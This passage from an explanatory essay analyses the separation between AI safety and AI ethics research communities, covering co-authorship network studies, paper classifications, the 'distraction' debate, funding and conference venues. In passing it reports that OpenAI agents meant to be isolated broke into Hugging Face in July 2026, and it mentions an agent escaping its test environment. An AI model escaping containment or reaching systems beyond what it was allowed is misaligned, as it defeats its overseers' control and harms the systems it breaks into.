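This matches the published result exactly. The same sum reproduces the rest of their homophily table to within rounding, so their calculation almost certainly had no third group for mixed authors.

Roytburg and Miller must have either assigned mixed authors to whichever field they leaned towards or taken the labels from another source, such as the language model's classification of each paper. If they had simply left mixed authors out, homophily among the remaining pure authors would be 100% by definition. Every paper by a pure ethics author has an ethics keyword and no paper by a pure safety author does, so the two can't have written a paper together.

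So the 83.1% probably includes many collaborations between people who have published in both fields but lean toward the same one. The figure is also based on the assumption that everyone belongs to one of two camps. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) had already rejected that picture as inaccurate.

### A fairer baseline for homophily

The published percentages don't include the share of links expected to stay within a group by chance, but they allow a rough estimate. About 55% of link ends belong to the safety group and 45% to the ethics group. If people chose partners without regard to field, about 51% of links would stay within a group, compared with the actual 83.1%.

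But 51% is too low a baseline, because writing a paper together pushes two people towards the same label. Suppose every researcher writes three papers, each with different co-authors, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is on safety or ethics. Two people who have written a safety paper together will each count as safety researchers if at least one of their other two papers is on safety, which happens three times in four. The chance that they end up with the same label is

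$$\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 62.5\%$$

Homophily would be well above 50% even though nobody in this example prefers their own field. Neither random comparison corrects for this, because shuffling the authors' labels or rewiring their links breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they wrote together. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels from them.

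A gap between 83% and a percentage in the sixties would still be substantial. Safety and ethics researchers mostly work within their own groups, though it is unclear how strongly they prefer to do so.

### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile and depends on a small elite. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for homophily.

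Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the corresponding table reports the top 5% of authors, who are on 88.1% of the paths. The word "papers" looks like a slip, though they kept it in the version published in July 2026. The figure would have been 86.4% with shuffled labels, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network.

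To test how fragile the connection was, they removed the best-connected authors and measured the paths again. After 100 removals, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero, which they take as a sign of a tenuous connection, but it also fell to zero in both random versions. After 200, the top 5% were still on 50.8% of the paths, compared with 47.5% with shuffled labels and 18.3% with rewired links. They write that the decline "far outpaces" the random versions, but by this measure it was slightly smaller than with shuffled labels and much smaller than with rewired links.

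Many research fields probably depend on a few well-connected people. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by a group of social science PhD students, found that a small number of researchers with several affiliations connected the safety research network. If safety researchers depend on such people to reach each other, it isn't surprising that they also depend on them to reach ethics researchers.

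The five-hop result does not prove that the two fields have split. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were within five hops, below the shuffled figure of 21.5%, but the figure for two ethics researchers was even lower, at 15.0%. For two safety researchers it was 23.6%. A likelier explanation is that ethics researchers work in smaller or more scattered teams, which makes them harder to reach from anywhere in the network.

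The difference nearly disappeared at seven hops, where 33.8% of cross-group pairs were connected, compared with an average of 34.8% within the groups. The remaining gap was not statistically significant.

### How well the labels fit governance research

Even an accurate measurement of these two groups would reveal little about governance, because most of the papers are about other topics. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences and compared the results with Roytburg and Miller's. The two studies had 4,317 papers in common and mostly agreed on which were ethics papers.

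Silva used a narrower definition of safety than Roytburg and Miller, centred on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Only 27.3% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller's language model had classed as safety met Silva's definition. Another 31.0% were about reliability or explanation, such as making an image classifier more robust, and 32.1% had no safety, ethics or reliability focus. Many of the people on the safety side of the 83.1% therefore probably don't work on frontier risk.

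Silva also counted governance papers and found 183 in ethics and 28 in safety. Together they make up 0.3% of all the papers and about 3% of those on safety or ethics. These numbers are a little low because Silva counted audits separately, with 178 papers in ethics and 13 in safety. But governance researchers are clearly too few to have much effect on either field's average.

Roytburg and Miller's keywords also work poorly for governance papers, because "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are both on the ethics list. A paper on inspecting data centres under a treaty could mention AI governance, match none of the safety terms and be labelled pure ethics. If it also mentioned existential risk, it would be labelled mixed. The labels may therefore understate the separation among governance authors.

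The results also depend on which papers each study includes. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they aren't peer-reviewed and partly to avoid counting papers twice. They included workshop papers only if they appeared in published proceedings, and the 2025 proceedings of ICML and NeurIPS weren't yet available. This excludes the 27 papers at the first ICML governance workshop. Silva excluded all workshop papers and preprints.

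Adding this work could raise or lower homophily. MIRI's six papers at the 2026 workshop came from a small team that often writes together, and more papers like these would raise it. A workshop paper co-written by an auditor of hiring software and a specialist in dangerous capabilities would lower it.

### Whether each side writes about the other

Researchers who never write together may still read each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) searched 3,555 ethics and safety papers for references to the other field. Their ethics group was everything published at FAccT and AIES from 2018 to July 2025. Their safety group combined peer-reviewed papers with preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so it includes some of the work missing from the conference counts.

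They found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Most of the references in the remaining papers were brief.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score each paper from one to four on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. By their thresholds, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other field's position.

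The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on fairness in loan decisions counts as disengaged if it doesn't discuss loss of control over AI, even though the topic may not have been relevant. Most papers in any field ignore most neighbouring fields, and the study doesn't compare these two with another pair, such as computer vision and robotics.

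The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and their scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. They checked every paper the model had marked as engaged but only 100 of the more than 3,000 others, so they could have missed some engagement.

Their ethics group is also defined by venue, so it includes frontier-risk work that appeared at FAccT, such as the paper by Casper and colleagues on what auditors need to see. When a paper like that discusses AI safety, it counts as an ethics paper engaging with safety research.

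### Topics and venues

The two fields write about harm differently. Silva found that 78% of ethics abstracts mention harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. About 10% of ethics papers and 1% of safety papers study people directly. Part of this difference comes from Silva's rules, which usually classify work on social bias as ethics. Silva also read only titles and abstracts, so the figures may miss safety papers that discuss who gets hurt only in the main text.

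Silva's figures on venues look more extreme than they are. Some 97.1% of safety papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences, and only 63 appeared at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a smaller conference on equity and access. But those three venues publish very few papers of any kind. Dividing by the size of the venues gives a different picture:

| Safety papers as a share of all papers | 2020–2025 | 2025 only |
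|---|---|---|
| FAccT, AIES and EAAMO | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Machine learning and language conferences | 3.1% | 6.4% |

Safety papers are therefore about as common at the ethics venues as anywhere else, though more might be expected at FAccT and AIES because they specialise in the effects of AI. There is no sign in the figures that safety researchers avoid these venues or that reviewers keep them out. Ethics researchers also publish elsewhere, with about two thirds of their papers appearing at the machine learning and language conferences.

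The two fields may be closer on governance than on most other subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both worry about weak governance and poor international coordination. Ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way to assign liability and hold people accountable, while safety papers focus more on technical reliability and misuse.

The 163 engaged papers tend to be about which values AI should serve and how to govern it, and they mostly avoid technical methods. None of the 59 papers that try to connect the fields deals with robustness against attacks, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. This also suggests that governance researchers know more about the other field than the averages imply, although there were too few papers to be sure.

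Fairness and frontier-risk researchers don't always take up the same questions. Among papers that try to connect the two fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discuss what public oversight needs, such as audits and incident reports. Only one of the 21 from ethics does, although auditing is a popular topic at FAccT.

### Some of the same names

Several people from the first ICML governance workshop also appear in recent FAccT and AIES programmes. This comparison covers only names that were easy to match, so it illustrates the overlap but doesn't give a rate for all authors.

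At least four of the workshop's eight organisers also had a paper at FAccT that year. Ben Bucknall, Anka Reuel, Fazl Barez and Robert Trager co-wrote *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Another co-author, Patricia Paskov, had a paper at the workshop.

Other people on the workshop's programme have published at these conferences on different subjects. Kevin Klyman co-wrote two workshop papers, and Stanford's AI laboratory lists Klyman as an author of a FAccT paper on why language models can't safely replace mental health providers (SAIL, 2025). Sarah Cen contributed to one workshop paper and later to an AIES paper on risk under the EU's AI Act.

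The organisers' FAccT paper examines whether countries such as the US and China could work together on AI safety without leaking sensitive information, and suggests that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas. This shows that frontier-risk work can get into FAccT, but not that its authors work with fairness researchers. Klyman's FAccT paper is about harm from chatbots that people already use, so the subject changed along with the venue.

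A proper test would match every author across the three programmes and check who had written with whom. The overlap among authors would probably be smaller than among the organisers, since people who organise workshops tend to know more of their field than most authors do.

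## Why the two communities are separate, and attempts to join them

Fairness-focused and frontier-risk researchers disagree about which AI harms to address first. They also depend on different funders and employers, and many learned different methods, so they might rarely meet even if they agreed.

### The critics' case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's authors objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability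 and exploitative labour practices.

They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking. But in a passage that Techdirt quoted, they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, and called longtermism a dangerous ideology. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI.

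Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case about regulation in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples of present harm include wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing. They argue that company laboratories publish poor research on imaginary scenarios, which distracts regulators from those harms. They cite the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden in 2023, which they considered toothless.

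Müller and Spielkamp give the most systematic version in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published in September 2025. They take long-term risks seriously but object to the arithmetic behind many arguments about extinction. If an official believes there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives, far more than anyone could attribute to biased software. If the official also counts everyone who would never be born, the expected loss exceeds any present harm.

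Müller and Spielkamp reply that the 1% is somebody's opinion, and that putting it into a formula makes it look like a measurement. The calculation also cannot account for rights, since nobody can say how many wrongful arrests equal a tiny change in the risk of extinction. They think genuine dialogue is impossible as long as such calculations dominate.

They also argue that a focus on distant risks suits AI companies, because research on those risks doesn't threaten current profits. This is true of some safety research, but not of all frontier-risk proposals. The treaty that MIRI wants, for example, would restrict AI training and could cost the companies far more than an audit law.

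In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. They trace the ideas that motivate this goal to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that AI developers use the language of safety to evade accountability. The origins of an idea can't settle whether a risk is real. Their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, also argues more practically that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test the safety of something as undefined as AGI.

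Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by testing one model for one ability, such as helping someone make a weapon. But if the model passes, they can't infer much about what a later, more general system might do.

### The case for preparing early

Frontier-risk researchers want rules and technical checks in place before a catastrophe, because legislators may not get another chance to act afterwards. With hiring software, legislators can still pass a law after the first victims complain.

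In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends this approach with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers, who also had no large trials to support their estimate, warned that cold weather could make the shuttle's seals fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died.

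Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable extinction risk. Machine learning researchers in one survey gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. If the actual risk were 500,000 times lower than that estimate, it would still equal the aviation limit.

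This argument concerns only people alive now, so it avoids much of AlgorithmWatch's objection to longtermism. It still relies on expert opinion, and it doesn't settle how to divide a budget, because a risk may deserve attention even if the next million dollars would do little to reduce it.

Fairness researchers can also use Price's rule to justify work on present harms. Müller and Spielkamp describe a route to catastrophe in which human rights violations weaken democracy, and the weakened states then fail to cooperate against existential threats. If that route is even slightly plausible, the rule covers work on those violations too.

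Events have made some of the frontier-risk agenda less speculative. Hanna and Bender wrote of a "fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue", but in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face. The attack was far from an extinction event, but dismissing every concern about loss of control as imaginary is now harder.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) answer the distraction argument by separating its two steps. Critics have to show that talk of existential risk caused the hype and investment around AI, and that the hype and investment drew effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that the faster development then made people worry. They accept that some distraction is possible when people talk only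 about abstract future systems and play down current harms.

### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States, through Prolific, a paid survey platform, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

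Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

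The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings:

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

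Only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 remained statistically significant after correcting for testing many hypotheses. The −0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance, and the third and largest study didn't reproduce it. Based on the published figures, the 95% range for that study's +0.11 is about −0.2 to +0.4. The headlines may therefore have slightly reduced how much people think immediate harms matter, but a large drop is unlikely.

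In every group, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least in the short term. Years of news coverage could have a different effect from five headlines. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a funder with $10 million may have to choose between testing models for dangerous abilities and auditing welfare software, even if equally worried about both.

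*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the study better, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

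### Money and political attention

Critics can't show that frontier-risk research takes money from fairness research unless they know what the funders would otherwise have done with it. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million for AI safety research from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism. Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to do the most good, and many prioritize existential risk. If the foundation would otherwise have spent the money on global health, fairness researchers lost nothing directly.

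The argument is stronger for public money, because governments are responsible for present harms as well as future ones. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the AI safety field used to have one main donor, but government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Investors also put about $268 million into safety startups. Ministers have to choose between frontier risk and fairness at some point, but new money for frontier risk doesn't prove that anyone cut fairness funding, because a government's AI budget can grow.

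Political attention is also limited. Müller and Spielkamp note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that people worried about frontier risk had access to an important office, but it doesn't show that discrimination received less time as a result. The EU's AI Act covers both the accuracy of systems that make decisions about people and severe risks from the most capable models, so legislators can deal with both in one law.

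*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of existential risk distract them from more immediate issues, but also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The article adds that neither side's usual framing fits the harms AI may do in poorer countries.

### Turning criticism into requirements

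Frontier-risk researchers, in turn, complain that an engineer can't do much with a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" unless someone explains what to change in the data, the model or the tests. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

Some fairness research identifies problems specific enough for a company to fix. AlgorithmWatch, for example, studied language models before elections in Germany and Switzerland and found that safeguards against misinformation did not effectively recognise regional candidates. Other recommendations aren't meant for engineers. If a benefits system shouldn't be making decisions, the city has to cancel the contract or give people a right of appeal.

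Precise requirements also have drawbacks. The four-fifths rule in the Pymetrics audit was easy for engineers to apply, but critics thought it too narrow. Safety researchers have similar trouble. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports one safety researcher's complaint that others in the field were obsessed with single scores that didn't measure what they were supposed to.

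### Employers, careers and standards of evidence

Much of the separation doesn't depend on these arguments. People worried about existential risk use the term *field-building* for recruiting and supporting researchers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did this through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The community's members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, according to Princeton CITP.

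A student who enters the field this way can find colleagues and a job without submitting to FAccT. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building this system, researchers escaped some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

Evidence on careers and methods comes from Bo and colleagues, who surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked how useful studies of people, such as interviews and experiments, were for dealing with particular risks, compared with methods such as automated tests. Their statistical model implies these differences in usefulness, where a positive number favours studying people:

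| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (serious and current) | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Human extinction (serious and in the future) | +0.41 | +0.09 |

Technical researchers were less enthusiastic about studying people, but still favoured it when the harm was current. Both groups saw less benefit in it for extinction, which is reasonable because extinction has not happened, so there are no victims to study. Part of the disagreement over evidence therefore comes from the kind of harm being studied, and would remain even if neither side were prejudiced against the other's methods.

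Technical researchers also reported less collaboration across disciplines than the sociotechnical and governance groups. Cost is one obstacle to more collaboration. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of people. Bo and colleagues point out that several large grant programmes for AI safety have mainly asked for technical work on alignment, which may discourage researchers from proposing other work.

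Respondents rated obstacles to studying people on a scale from zero to four. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, but effects on their careers averaged only 0.9. Career pressure was still a problem for some, including a doctoral student who described making socially minded research look like ordinary AI work to satisfy a supervisor. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from a conference meant to unite safety and ethics, so researchers with no interest in the other community are probably underrepresented.

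Venue rules add to the separation. FAccT excludes "purely hypothetical" concerns, and researchers who write about frontier risks may be reluctant to submit when they don't know how reviewers will interpret that phrase.

Open hostility is rare in published papers. The figures from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also differ between the fields:

| Share of papers that | Ethics | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the other field's position | 1.48% | 0.34% |
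| Place both fields' concerns side by side | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Try to connect the two fields | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely to attack, but only 26 did so. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to record the positions on particular risks and remedies in these three groups of papers. Of the 1,254 positions, 71% were supportive, 26% supportive with conditions and just over 1% opposed. They did not check these labels against an independent human judgement, so the exact shares are uncertain.

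These figures suggest that institutions keep the fields apart from day to day more than open disagreement does. But ideas and institutions are hard to separate completely. A researcher who thinks extinction is a fantasy won't apply to a foundation that exists to prevent it, and will probably never write a paper attacking it either. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) similarly acknowledges that money and competition contribute to the divide but argues that blaming them alone is simplistic.

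### Work that crosses the line

Some researchers have tried to define the subject so that it includes both groups. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition: any project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so an audit of hiring software would qualify. They find that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

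Others look for causal links between present and future harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing systems could affect other known sources of existential risk. Kasirzadeh's later work treats algorithmic bias and loss of control as parts of one problem, in which people gradually lose power over the systems that affect them. On this view, a government that can't correct a faulty benefits system has a weakness that would matter more with stronger AI.

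FAccT now invites "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think it's still unclear what the term means in practice and how such work differs from other safety research.

Practical problems may be easier to share than definitions. Both communities want outsiders to be able to audit AI systems without depending on the companies that built them. The FAccT paper by Casper and colleagues on access to models is useful whether an auditor is looking for political bias or for help with weapons. Incident reporting can also serve both, because a regulator can use the same system for a wrongful arrest and for an agent that escapes its test environment.

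Researchers in both fields also doubt whether current tests measure the right things. Of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as engaging with the other field or combining the two, about three quarters on each side discussed what evidence a safety claim needs.

Joint research would be especially useful where one safeguard interferes with another. For example, some methods for reducing toxic text have made language models biased against marginalised groups. Suppose a filter that blocks questions about weapons also refuses harmless questions from people who write in a regional dialect. A safety team that measures only blocked attacks would call the filter a success, and a fairness team might remove it without knowing which attacks it had blocked. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that require a model to both resist attacks and treat groups fairly.

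A few people, such as Kevin Klyman and Sarah Cen, already publish in both settings, but an author can do this without working with anyone from the other community.

### FAccT's wider call

For its 2025 meeting, FAccT replaced its list of topics with a longer one to promote its "big tent". The program chairs also recruited reviewers from a wide range of fields. After the selection, the chairs admitted there was "certainly more room for improvement" and asked their successors to encourage researchers in less well represented areas, which they did not name.

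It's hard to tell what the wider call achieved. Submissions rose in 2025, but they were also rising at many other computer science conferences. In Silva's counts, safety papers made up a larger share of papers at FAccT and similar conferences in 2025 than over 2020–2025 as a whole. Their share grew even more at machine learning and language conferences, so growth in safety research could explain the whole increase at FAccT.

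FAccT has not published a count of papers written jointly by researchers from the two communities. None of its six focus areas is specifically about AI safety, so a paper isn't guaranteed reviewers from both. The 2027 call for papers lists more topics but keeps the rule against hypothetical concerns, so the longer list probably helps frontier-risk authors who study institutions more than those who write about future treaties.

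### The conferences on safe and ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has made the most direct attempt to bring the communities together, with conferences in 2025 and 2026. Bo and colleagues chose to recruit at the 2026 meeting because it attracts many technical safety researchers, which FAccT and AIES do not, as well as people from industry, government and nonprofits.

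Roytburg and Miller praise the association for an "inaugural act of unification", but note that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. People at such a conference can spend days hearing only from their own side. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint tracks and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together, with mixed panels to review the work. Their proposal suggests that this was not yet normal practice.

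Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 participants in the 2026 conference. They liked having a venue for several disciplines but felt that it still reflected safety more than ethics. A governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and a sociotechnical researcher thought the attempt to bridge the two communities "didn't quite work this year". These quotes are from only two interviewees, and most of the 17 had some experience of research with people, so they may have noticed the absence of such research more than others would.

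The conference has at least helped people study the divide. Bo and colleagues found many of their participants through it, and Roytburg and Miller addressed their network analysis to its community. Joint papers on AI itself would be better evidence of success, but neither study counts them for the 2025 or 2026 meeting.

Requiring people from the two fields to write together could also backfire. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where researchers add a weak study of people to make their work look well grounded. A compulsory co-author from the other field could similarly be included just for appearance. Mixed review panels carry less of this risk because they change who judges the work without requiring anyone to collaborate. The first ICML governance workshop promised something close to this, with technical and policy specialists both reviewing each paper.

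### Reasons to keep separate venues

Price recommends an inclusive community that works on short-term and long-term risks together. Such a community wouldn't necessarily need a single conference, and merging the existing ones would have drawbacks.

Reviewers with shared training can judge details that others would miss. Someone who understands how chips round numbers can check a scheme for verifying a data centre's work, and someone who knows interview research can tell whether ten interviews were enough. A merged conference would have to match every paper with a suitable reviewer or risk sending it to someone who distrusts the whole method. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers.

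Critics also need somewhere to publish work that powerful people in the field dislike. FAccT, for example, published the 2022 critique of its own ties to technology companies. Fairness researchers might find it harder to set the agenda or criticise the funders at a joint conference where the other side had most of the money. Frontier-risk researchers have a similar interest in a venue where they don't have to begin every paper by arguing that catastrophe is possible.

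Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more joint work on shared problems, but they accept that some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values and that a healthy field should preserve them. If one group wants to keep powerful models closed to prevent misuse and another wants them open to limit the power of a few companies, a vague joint statement would hide a choice that regulators have to make. Separate groups can also try different approaches, which is useful when nobody knows which will work.

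Because the two communities are separate, researchers may reinvent each other's tools and neglect problems that need both kinds of knowledge. Organisers could reduce these risks without merging the venues. For a paper on a weapons filter that might treat dialect speakers unfairly, FAccT could recruit one reviewer who knows how to attack the filter, and the ICML workshop could recruit one who knows how to measure discrimination.
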